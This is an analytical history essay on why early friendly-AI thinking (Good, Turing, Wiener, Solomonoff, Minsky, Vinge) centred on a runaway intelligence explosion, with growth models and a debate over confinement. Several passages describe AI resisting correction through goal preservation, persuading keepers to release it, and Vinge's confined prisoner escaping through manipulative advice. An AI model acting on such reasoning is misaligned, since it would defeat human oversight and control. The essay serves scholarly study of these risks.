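# Why the early friendly-AI debate was framed around a runaway intelligence explosion

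## The argument in five steps and the terms it uses

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence whose goals lead it to benefit people and not harm them, however capable it becomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term around 2000 at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that set out to build such a machine and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He and other early advocates of friendly AI thought a machine of roughly human ability might keep improving its own design until it far surpassed human intelligence, possibly too fast for anyone to step in. They therefore treated the machine's goals as a problem to solve in advance, though no program at the time came close to posing the danger.

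In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined friendliness by how a machine behaves and left open how its designers produce that behavior. His definition covers every AI that can make plans in the real world, including those far above human level, so he ruled out any safeguard that works only while the machine is misinformed or of limited intelligence.

The case for solving the problem early runs in five steps:

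1. A machine that is good enough at designing machines can improve itself or build a better successor.
2. Each gain speeds the next, so the passage from human level to far beyond it is short.
3. After that passage, people can no longer contain the machine or correct it.
4. The machine's goals will not be good by default.
5. So the goals must be right before the process begins.

Steps 1 and 2 together describe an intelligence explosion, the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 term for a process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. A hard takeoff lasts hours to weeks, and a soft one lasts years or longer. Other writers use different cutoffs. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* calls a takeoff of months or years "moderate" and keeps "slow" for decades or centuries,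 so a three-year takeoff is soft by the first definition and moderate by the second. Containment means keeping an AI harmless by limiting what it can reach or do, whatever its goals are. The best-known form is "boxing", or sealing the AI off from the outside world.

### How one improvement leads to the next

In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves itself or its successor in a way that also makes the improved system better at making the next improvement. A program that shrinks its own files has improved itself, but it is no better at improving programs, so the process stops there.

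Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave step 1 a careful philosophical form. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than any of them. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so this machine can design a better machine than any that people could design. Because people designed it, it can therefore design a machine better than itself, and so can its successor. Enough repetitions produce what Chalmers calls superintelligence, a system at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

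The argument depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that a rise in intelligence always brings a proportionate rise in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He shows how it could fail. A 10 percent gain in intelligence might allow only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, with each later gain half the one before. The total improvement would then never exceed about 21 percent. Chalmers doubts that returns would diminish this way, because small differences in ability between people can make large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have produced nothing of importance. This example is suggestive at best, because it compares two people on one problem and gives little guide to the hundredth improvement of a machine, after all the easy improvements have been made.

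How people build the first such machine also matters. Chalmers notes that biological reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but reproducing more skilfully doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain in software has the same limit, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. But programs and learning algorithms nearly always leave room for improvement. The early friendly-AI writers had in mind a seed AI, which would start below or near human level and improve its own design from there. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* presents this as one of several paths to general intelligence. Chalmers grants that the process could in principle start below human level, but his clearest example of a system able to start it is humanity.

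A machine that can improve itself might not do so. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) repeats a standard answer that self-improvement is an instrumental goal, useful for almost any final goal, because a more capable machine gets more of whatever it pursues. Chalmers is less sure. He thinks a lack of motivation, in people or in machines, is the most likely obstacle to an explosion, and he notes that an intelligent machine might see that building its own replacement is against its interests.

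### Increasing returns and the growth equation

Nothing so far makes the process quick. A chain of ever better machines could take a thousand years. Step 2 adds the speed, and a simple equation shows what it assumes:

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here I is capability, t is time, and dI/dt is the rate at which capability grows. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent p sets how strongly further progress depends on present capability. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes this equation as the common starting point for recent models of self-improving AI.

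Each case starts with a machine whose capability is 1, and k is chosen so that the first doubling takes two years. The cases then differ only in p.

| p | Capability after t years | Length of successive doublings | After ten years | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.207t)² | 2, 2.8, 4, 5.7 … years | about 9.4 times the start | about 148 years |
| 1 | 2^(t/2) | 2, 2, 2, 2 … years | 32 times the start | about 20 years |
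| 2 | 1/(1 − t/4) | 2, 1, ½, ¼ … years | no value: diverges at year four | just under 4 years |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. When p is below 1, the doublings get longer, though growth never stops. When p is exactly 1, they stay the same length, which is what "exponential" means. When p is above 1, they get shorter, and this is called increasing returns because each gain in capability makes the next proportional gain come sooner.

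Ord illustrates the case p = 2 with a toy model from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AI researchers that run on computers work to double computer speed, and the first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling, which requires the same amount of work, takes one year. The ones after that take six months, then three months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … sums to four, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

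No real machine becomes infinitely capable in year four, and Ord doubts that anyone who works on these models believes otherwise. The equation must stop describing the world before then, because the machine reaches a physical limit or because some neglected obstacle takes over. Intelligence may have a maximum, but Ord puts more weight on a minimum for what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the loop from one improvement to the next. In the example with p = 2, capability climbs from a hundred to a thousand times its starting value in about thirteen days. That cannot happen if building each new system takes a month, whatever the exponent. The equation may still fit well for a while before it fails, though, and in this example capability can increase enormously even in a short time.

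Exponential growth is not runaway growth in this sense, though people often use "runaway" for anything very fast. With p = 1, if the first doubling takes two years, so does the tenth, and a thousandfold gain takes two decades. Increasing returns do not guarantee a quick explosion either. With p = 1.1 and the same first doubling, the equation diverges only around year thirty, and after ten years capability is about 59 times its starting level, less than double the exponential figure. Ord also warns that if AI merely made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's progress at the human pace, along with many of the dangers.

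Step 2 therefore requires a transition that is short compared with the time people need to notice a problem and respond. Increasing returns are one way to get such a transition, and they give the explosion its name. The equation doesn't determine the value of p, which economists and AI researchers have since tried to estimate from data.

It is also unclear what I measures. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress over time looks roughly linear in Elo points, the usual rating scale, and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct. Everitt and colleagues list this among the objections that the computer scientist Toby Walsh raised against the explosion. It weakens any claim that intelligence "is growing exponentially" without naming a scale. It has less force against the extreme case, because if capability goes to infinity at year four, so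 does its logarithm. Even then, the machine may lack abilities that the chosen scale leaves out.

### Control, goals and the word "before"

That last possibility bears on step 3. Chalmers observes that an explosion in one ability, such as programming, leads to an explosion in another only if the two are correlated. A machine that became superhuman at writing software but stayed poor at understanding people would be a different problem to confine from one that excelled at both. Those who accept step 3 assume that the gains are broad, or at least that a superb designer could build a system with whatever ability the designer lacked.

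Given that assumption, Chalmers thinks containment of a far superhuman machine is almost certain to fail. A perfectly sealed machine is useless, because no one can observe it without letting information out. And because people can open the box, a machine that understands human psychology can look for words that will persuade them to do so. Everitt and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might also think up to a million times faster than a human, which would give it more than a thousand years of thought in a day. Chalmers is more hopeful about machines at or slightly above human level, which he thinks people could study in isolation, at least initially.

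Correction could fail even if the machine is not trying to escape. Everitt and colleagues include goal preservation among the instrumental goals. A machine that pursues a goal has reason to prevent changes to it, since a future version with different goals would no longer pursue it. People who tried to correct the machine late would then face resistance from a machine cleverer than they are.

Step 4 is the claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily be benevolent. If it were, the earlier steps would not matter. The claim usually rests on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. On this view, a brilliant machine built to compute digits of π would keep computing them and never conclude that the task was pointless. A machine could also do harm without having hostile goals. Chalmers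 gives the example of a machine that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, and expects that people would not survive it in the long run.

The opposing view draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If intelligence brings that kind of rationality, an intelligence explosion would also bring what Chalmers calls a morality explosion. Chalmers leans towards David Hume's view that reason leaves values open, but he does not claim certainty. Even a fair chance that Hume was right is reason enough not to rely on a machine's intelligence to make it moral.

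Steps 1 and 4 alone show only that someone must attend to the goals of self-improving machines at some point. The word "before" in step 5 depends on both the claim about speed and the claim about lost control. Suppose first that people do eventually lose control, but the climb takes thirty years. Machines a little above human level would then exist for years while people could still contain them. A flawed goal would become apparent in a weak machine, and its designers could repair it and apply the lesson to the next one. They would still face a deadline, but it might fall decades after self-improvement began. Now suppose instead that the climb takes a week, but people can switch off or rewrite even the most capable machine it produces. They could still correct a mistake in the goals after that week.

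If the transition to superhuman intelligence is short and people cannot control the system afterwards, the last safe time to set its goals is at the start. Yudkowsky's requirement was "Get it right the first time", meaning that the first version to reach superhuman level must contain no error from which people cannot recover. Ord has more recently raised the same worry, arguing that larger jumps in power between one system and the next take away society's chance to learn from the harmful effects of moderately powerful systems.

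Chalmers suggested that designers slow the passage down by giving the first machines a strong aversion to creating successors, studying each generation at leisure, and only then deciding whether to permit another. He called the scheme very far from foolproof. Step 5 also still partly applies, because the aversion is itself a value that the designers would have to get right in the first machine.

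## 1951–1965: I. J. Good links runaway improvement to the question of control

Alan Turing and the mathematician Norbert Wiener both warned that people might lose control of thinking machines, but neither warning depended on machines that redesign themselves. I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, added the idea of self-improvement. He described an intelligence explosion in 1959, 1962 and 1965, and each time gave a different explanation of what would keep the machines on people's side.

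### Losing control without an explosion

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, Turing (1951) argued that a machine could learn to think. It would start out simple, and a schoolmaster would educate it through a typewriter keyboard and two keys that stood for pleasure and pain. Turing then considered what would follow if such machines were possible. Once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. Turing concluded that people would have to expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

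Turing's machines outgrow their teachers by learning, without building successors. One passage comes close to describing self-improvement. Turing expected a well-educated machine to eventually investigate its own rule for choosing between conflicting lessons of experience, and thought it might arrive at a far more sophisticated one. But he didn't claim that a better rule would bring the next improvement sooner. He also allowed a mechanic to return a faulty machine to an earlier state so that the schoolmaster could repeat the lessons, and he never explained when this remedy would stop working.

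In a second broadcast that year, Turing said that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though the species would still feel humbled. *Mocking AI Panic*, an article on early fears of AI, interprets him as making fun of people who worried about machines out of control, and quotes his comparison with the danger that the pig or the rat might supersede us. He was certainly joking in part, but his points that machines would not die and could teach each other are real reasons to expect them to overtake humans. He gave these points only a few sentences and proposed nothing about what goals the machines should have.

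Wiener (1960), the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that a machine could escape human control by being faster than people, even if it was not more intelligent. If a driver reacts too slowly, the car may hit a wall before the driver can stop it. Similarly, people may not understand how a machine performs a task until long after it has finished, when their criticism no longer matters.

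His evidence was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy by studying the record of its past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. This is modest evidence for a loss of control, because the programmer only lost a game and could still switch the machine off, but it does show that a machine can find strategies its maker did not foresee.

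Wiener thought the off switch was less of a safeguard than it seemed, because an operator who is able to stop a machine may not know when to do so until it is too late. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no sense of his body's position. A factory owner who programs a bottle plant for maximum productivity may be bankrupt, with a warehouse of unsalable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games could do far more harm. If the rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival.

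Wiener concluded that if a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that people cannot interfere in time, they had better be sure before starting it that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

This is step 5 without steps 1 and 2. Wiener based "get the purpose right first" on speed of operation alone, and he expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level of thought for a long time. His warning applies to one operation at a time, so if the bottle maker goes bankrupt, its successor can write a better program. Of Wiener's examples, only the war machine might leave nobody to learn from the mistake. A self-improving machine would widen the problem, because a wrong purpose in the first machine could shape everything that came after it.

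### Good's first two versions

In a December 1958 lecture at IBM, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), Good discussed the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's brain-inspired design for a machine that learns to classify what it senses. He first defined learning, saying that an organisation with an aim learns if it uses experience to change its procedure in ways that tend to improve it. The method of making those changes is itself a procedure, so experience can improve it too. Good called this learning of type II and noted that one could carry on to higher types.

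This is already a recursive idea, though an understated one. Good saw that a machine that rewards itself for improving must be able to recognize an improvement. He knew how to write a test for this in simple cases, such as sorting points into clusters, but not in general ones, where he suggested that the machine should favor simple hypotheses. A machine that designs other machines faces the same difficulty, since it needs some test of which design is better.

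Later in the lecture, Good argued that once people had a good enough machine, they could use it to design an even better one, and an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. He thought the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He added, "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings."

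Here Good discussed the self-improving machine and its goals together. If machines will decide how things turn out, the outcome depends on what they are trying to do. Good did not explain how to give a machine the aim of serving people, or what would count as serving them. He also did not say that the machine had to be given this aim before the explosion, though he seems to have meant that.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a 1962 collection he edited, Good described a route to the explosion. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of them came after the human form appeared, so he reasoned that the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, people could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby. "With a further small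 percentage increase in cost" they could reach the baby Newton and better. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

The last step, going beyond Newton, matters most. Newton's brain was a human brain, so a baby Newton would plausibly cost little more than an ordinary baby. That reasoning doesn't help estimate the cost of going beyond Newton, because no living example exists.

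Good expected an explosive development in science at this stage, and in a note he defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Medicine might advance greatly every month, with human scientists playing a lesser role. His definition requires scientific progress to be fast, but not to keep accelerating. In the growth equation, a machine could meet it with p equal to 1 or less, as long as the pace was high.

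Good considered the possibility that a machine would be too selfish to replace itself with a better one. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. This removes the machine's reason to refuse, but it also makes a selfish machine more capable.

In discussing control, Good had shifted his focus from the machines' aims to who would own them. He still said they would have to be properly "motivated" to give useful political and economic advice. To the objection that machines feel no pleasure or pain, he replied that homing missiles already behave as if they had motives, and that machines might be able to feel after all. But his main safeguard was for the world to end up with a single machine of this kind, run by the United Nations, because separate machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, the machines could hold a summit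 conference by satellite and would presumably decide to connect themselves into one. Good called this a possible route to world government.

The proposal specifies which people should be in charge but does not show that they would stay in charge. The satellite summit suggests they would not, since the machines there make the most important decision themselves.

Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He admitted that he might be wrong and that machines might have a ceiling. If they did, they would still be fantastically useful for retrieving information, and they would also translate languages and write music and poetry, most of it uninspired compared with the work of gifted people. The main hope for explosive progress would then be specially bred men and women, who might find a way to raise the machines' ceiling. He thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed, but gave no argument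 for this.

### The ultraintelligent machine

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the idea of runaway improvement its lasting form. Good had presented it at conferences in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. Most of the paper concerns how groups of neurons might represent meaning, because Good believed that designers would need to understand the brain, human thought or both. According to the paper's table of contents, the section on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about four of some fifty pages.

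Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines". Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that people would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

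In this version, people learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. A hostile machine could recommend whatever suited it, so something must make the machine docile before anyone asks for its advice. Good did not say what would, and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later complained that Good had not pursued the consequences. Wiener had also given a reason to doubt that docility and great ability would combine easily. People want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He imagined how often a clever Greek slave must have dominated a less intelligent Roman master.

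Another remark in Good's paper makes the condition harder to meet. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" If people cannot guess how the later machines will work, they cannot prepare safeguards for each one. They would have to get the first machine right and rely on it to pass on its docility, though Good did not draw this conclusion himself.

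People quoting Good sometimes leave out his condition. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, an online collection at organism.earth, ends the sentence just before it. The filmmaker James Barrat complains of the same habit in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on the dangers of AI. He notes that writers also tend to leave out the opening sentence of Good's paper, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

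That sentence shows that Good wanted the machine built early. Barrat connects it with the threats of the period, above all war and the nuclear arms race, which Good thought people could escape only through better thinking. Good expected the machines to create social problems, but thought they might solve those as well as the ones that "microbes and men" had created. If survival depends on building the machine early, delay is dangerous too, so designers cannot simply wait until they are sure of its docility. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

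### Would the gains grow?

The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had objected that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that this showed highly intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost.

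This reply matters more to the argument than the famous definition, because it is a claim about how hard it is to improve machines beyond human level. If doubling the budget is enough, machines will soon pass that level, but if the next step costs a thousand times as much, Bowden's objection holds for a long time. Good was thinking of the speed of electronics, which he put at perhaps a million times that of the brain, though he also thought an ultraintelligent machine would need an enormous number of parts working in parallel. Neither estimate shows that doubling the budget would produce a mind far beyond any human one.

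Good's definition compares the machine with any one man, but large teams build advanced machines over many years. A machine could outthink every individual engineer and still be worse at design than the organisation that made it. The words "far surpass" may be strong enough to rule this out. If they are not, the definition can require the machine to be better at design than any group of people. The argument then shows that the machine could design a better machine than people could.

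Good's step from machines that "could design even better machines" to an "explosion" is harder to justify. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, and the first design takes a year. A thousandfold gain then takes 73 generations. If each design takes 10 percent less time than the one before, those generations take just under ten years. If every design takes a year, they take 73 years. If each design takes 20 percent longer than the one before, because improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, they take about three million years. Each machine designs a better one in all three cases, as Good said it could, so his word "unquestionably" depends on an unstated assumption about how long successive improvements take.

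Good knew of reasons why improvement might slow down. In a note to the 1962 chapter, he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would face organisational problems it could not overcome, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large. That might explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are. He preferred other explanations. Neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise, and the head about as large as it can be without making a person top-heavy. Those limits would not bind a machine, but a machine might still face the organisational problem. Good also cited a colleague's warning that experiments on small artificial networks might mislead because large ones could behave differently.

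An editor added a separate objection in brackets at the end of the same chapter. Some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example, psychical research, is dated, but the objection still holds because greater intelligence speeds up a solution only when thinking is the limiting factor.

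*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a much later essay, illustrates the point by comparing intelligence to a searchlight. Greater intelligence extends the light's reach, but each discovery may also lie farther away than the last. An explosion requires the reach to grow faster than the distances. The analogy identifies the right comparison but doesn't show which grows faster. Yudkowsky later opened a long paper on the explosion with Good's paragraph and treated the growth rate as an open problem.

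### From survival to extinction

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke brought the idea to a wider public in *The Mind of the Machine*, published in Playboy in 1968. He described a chain reaction in which machines rapidly improve themselves, with generations that might last only a few months, leading to a "mental explosion". Clarke gave no more reason than Good had for expecting the reaction to keep going, but he saw the threat more readily. Good had written that building an ultraintelligent machine would be playing with fire, but that people had played with fire before and used it to keep the other animals at bay. Clarke answered that people might be in the position of those animals this time.

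Clarke also quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT, who had asked whether people could retain some control of such machines, "assuming that we would want to". Clarke found the last phrase ominous and wrote that hardly any studies had addressed it. His own advice, though, was that people should settle questions of work, education and population while they still had some say. He expected people and machines to live together peacefully for centuries. When he quoted Good on the last invention, he left out the condition that the machine be docile.

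Good later changed his mind about the opening sentence of his 1965 paper. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award, and he submitted a short biography written in the third person. In it he explained that he had written the sentence during the Cold War, and said he now suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival". Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony, but Barrat got a copy years later from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant and friend.

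Good's reason was political. By 1998 he thought international competition would keep people from preventing the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings. In 1962 he had imagined the American and Russian machines settling their differences by joining together. He did not say he had found a flaw in the explosion argument or a new reason to expect machines to be disobedient.

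## 1983–1998: the dispute over whether a superhuman machine could be confined

Good had relied on the first superhuman machine being docile without explaining what would make it so. Confinement looked more dependable, because a machine's goals would matter much less if people could lock it in and inspect whatever it produced. Vernor Vinge, a novelist who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, became the best-known opponent of this idea.

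Vernor Vinge came to the subject through fiction. In a January 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity". As a novelist, he complained that nobody could any longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. He published his case against confinement ten years later, after others had raised the problem of control.

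### Minsky's genie and Solomonoff's researchers

Minsky (1984), in an epilogue to Vinge's novel *True Names*, predicted that programmers would stop writing step-by-step instructions. They would instead express what they wanted in words, gestures or examples, and large intelligent programs would write the code. He thought this was risky because people who leave the choice of means to a servant may discover too late that the servant misunderstood the goal, and because they tend to overrate how well they know the goal themselves. Minsky did not think minds contain clear wishes that only need translating, as people assume when they say "I know what I would like to happen, but I can't quite express it."

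Minsky thought the "ultimate risk" was to build goal-seeking programs that increase their own abilities. People would want the power, but they would also want to avoid the work of deciding what they want. He compared this to a person who gets three wishes from a genie and uses the first to ask what he wants most. Minsky thought "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for machines that powerful to place their goals ahead of ours.

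Minsky's illustrations, such as Jack Williamson's robots that protect people from themselves, come from fiction and are not evidence, but his argument about wishes doesn't depend on them. Wiener had told designers to give a machine the purpose they really desire. If Minsky is right, designers may have no settled purpose to give it, and a machine that helps them form one also shapes the standard they would use to judge the machine. Minsky did not discuss how fast such programs would grow.

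Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) contains a more detailed model than the toy version Ord uses. Solomonoff expected a general theory of problem solving in 1 to 50 years, followed by a machine that could usefully work on improving itself. Nobody had such a machine in 1985. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several fields, but he could not get it to devise good rules of thumb for itself.

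Solomonoff's arithmetic starts once machines can do a computer scientist's work:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the computer-science community, counting people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. In the first equation, this spending adds new machines to the community, and a given budget adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, the rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set the constant A at about 0.173, so that the original community would halve the cost of computing every four years, and a community twice as large would do so every two years.

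Together the equations give

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

When c is large, the c² term dominates, giving the growth equation with p = 2. For any positive R, the community becomes infinite after a finite time, at what Solomonoff called the "infinity point". If a year's spending would buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community, that point comes after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it comes after about 11 years, and with a hundredth after about 21 and a half. Cutting the budget by 99 percent makes the wait less than five times as long, so the budget matters much less than the assumption in the second equation.

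Solomonoff used the middle case for his forecast. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would cost $10,000 in 2025. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would then cost $100 million. With spending of $10 million a year, the infinity point would come around 2036. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but he thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold between 2025 and 2036.

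The equations make the hundredfold figure less reliable than it sounds. In the middle case, the community takes more than five years to double, reaches ten times its original size just before year ten, and reaches a hundred times only about six weeks before the infinity point. Growing from ten to a hundred times takes about a year, during which the price of computing has to fall a hundredfold. The model leaves out the new factories that new chips need.

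Solomonoff said the critical assumption was that prices would keep falling. Several technologies then in sight might sustain the fall for a while, but beyond those he admitted he had only faith based on past performance. He did not worry that doubling the number of researchers might fail to double the pace. In an afterthought, he leaned toward expecting it to more than double the pace, because the parts of one large machine could share ideas far more fully than separate scientists can.

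Solomonoff also did not treat the machines as adversaries. He worried that people would receive a century of inventions in a single year, when they had used nuclear energy badly even with many years to think about it. He wanted the machines to explain each new technology, and he thought people would be foolish to use one they could not understand. People could also ask the machines to predict the results of social policies, but he noticed that a public prediction can bring about what it predicts. If one forecast had many people hurt and another had nobody hurt, either might come true if published, so whoever picked the forecast would also be picking the outcome. Solomonoff proposed giving the machine ethical guidelines for the choice, or leaving the choice to a human intermediary. His example shows that a machine confined to answering questions can still change the world, although he was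 not writing about confinement.

### Drexler's laboratory and Vinge's prisoner

Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced many readers to nanotechnology, which means building things atom by atom with molecule-sized machines. Drexler wanted researchers to experiment freely in a sealed laboratory. The Foresight Institute, in a chapter on accidents and abuse, explains that the small scale helps because a few cubic microns make a large workshop for such devices. A centimetre of wall around a device is like kilometres of wall around a person, and a spark of static electricity could incinerate the device instantly.

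In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) reported that Drexler agreed superhuman machines would arrive soon and threaten the human status quo, but thought people could confine them with rules or physical barriers and then examine and safely use their results. Vinge described this as Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution".

Physical containment suits nanotechnology better than it suits a superhuman machine. A nanotechnologist wants to keep matter in, and can destroy it if anything goes wrong. But a perfectly sealed machine is useless, as Chalmers later pointed out, so its keepers have to let some ideas out, and their safety depends on how well they examine those ideas.

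Vinge replied at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, where he also predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and compared the machine to a person confined to a house, with limited access to outside data, whose masters think a million times more slowly. Over what felt like years to the prisoner, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

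At that ratio, one hour for the masters is a million hours, or about 114 years, for the prisoner. A prisoner who needed five years to work out the advice would finish in under three minutes of the masters' time. Nobody could follow the prisoner's reasoning as it happened or interrupt it at the right moment.

But the ratio measures only thinking time. If a master takes ten seconds to read a message and answer it, the prisoner waits nearly four months. A hundred such exchanges take about seventeen minutes outside and 32 years inside, and the prisoner learns only what is in a hundred short answers. If the prisoner needs the result of an experiment that takes an hour, the wait is 114 years. Thinking alone also changes nothing outside the house, so the prisoner's advice works only if someone follows it. The masters could also ration answers instead of hours and switch the machine off between them,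 so it would have no time to think while they deliberated.

These limits offer less protection if the machine already knows a great deal. It could then put years of thought into a reply that a master reads in ten seconds. The outcome depends on whether such a reply can mislead a careful reader, and Vinge offered no evidence about that. A reader who followed Solomonoff's rule and used only what he understood would be harder to mislead, but he would have to discard much of what made the machine worth building.

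Vinge regarded speed as the lesser part of superhuman intelligence. He called a fast mind of human quality "weakly superhuman" and thought it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. "Strong superhumanity" would mean a better kind of mind. He asked whether a thousand years of life as a very fast dog would add up to any human insight. This comparison weakens his story about the prisoner. If more time can't take a dog beyond what dogs can grasp, it gives a fast human mind only the ideas that a human could eventually have. Its human masters might have thought of the same ideas when they designed the house. Vinge did not argue separately that strong superhumanity would defeat confinement, presumably because he thought it obvious.

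### Rules, rivals and the avalanche

Drexler's other safeguard was to build rules into the machine, like the laws in Isaac Asimov's stories that forbid robots to harm people. Vinge found this a wonderful dream. He imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities that could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9 percent of its time free. But he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly inferior to one without them, so human competition would favor the more dangerous machines.

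A rule that forbids whole classes of action probably does make a machine less capable, because some useful plans will fall into the forbidden classes. How much less depends on the rule, and Vinge did not examine any. The argument from competition is also incomplete, because a general who expects an unrestricted machine to turn on him has no reason to prefer it, however capable it is. Vinge's conclusion follows if owners underestimate that danger or fear a rival's machine more than their own.

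Vinge again cited competition to argue that governments would not abstain from building such a machine. Even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it, he wrote, progress would continue, because advances in automation bring such economic, military or even artistic advantages that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". The same argument counts against confinement, since a country that spends a month examining each of its machine's results will fall behind a rival that acts on its own machine's advice at once, at least until that advice turns out to be bad.

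Vinge also expected the decisive step to surprise the researchers who took it. He imagined them protesting that their earlier models had all been catatonic and that they had only been tweaking some parameters. Such researchers would probably not have confined their machine beforehand, since they would have had no reason to think it necessary.

Vinge thought people could still influence how the process began. He wrote that even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things, and that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" so that events turn out less badly than they otherwise might. This is close to the demand that a machine's goals be right before self-improvement begins. But Vinge did not say which conditions to establish, and he warned that the right nudge might not be clear.

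Vinge looked for a safer approach in what he called intelligence amplification, the use of computers and networks to make people themselves more intelligent. He thought it was probably an easier road to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. But in *Technological Singularity*, the version of his essay for *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge (1993) admitted that he had not found any clearly safer approaches this way. Amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and people have evolved over millions of years to be rivals. A mind built from scratch might turn out more benign or far worse, and Vinge had no way to tell which.

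### The Extropians argue about speed

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed Vinge's claims between 6 and 19 September on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. They argued about how fast the change would be and whether people could understand superhuman minds at all. None of the fifteen posts in a published selection discusses confinement.

Hal Finney thought humans could understand a little about minds far greater than their own. Butterflies know almost nothing about people, but they instinctively avoid large animals, and so get one important fact about people right. Humans might similarly foresee some simple things about far greater minds. That would help them stay out of the way, though a butterfly's knowledge gives it no control over what people do.

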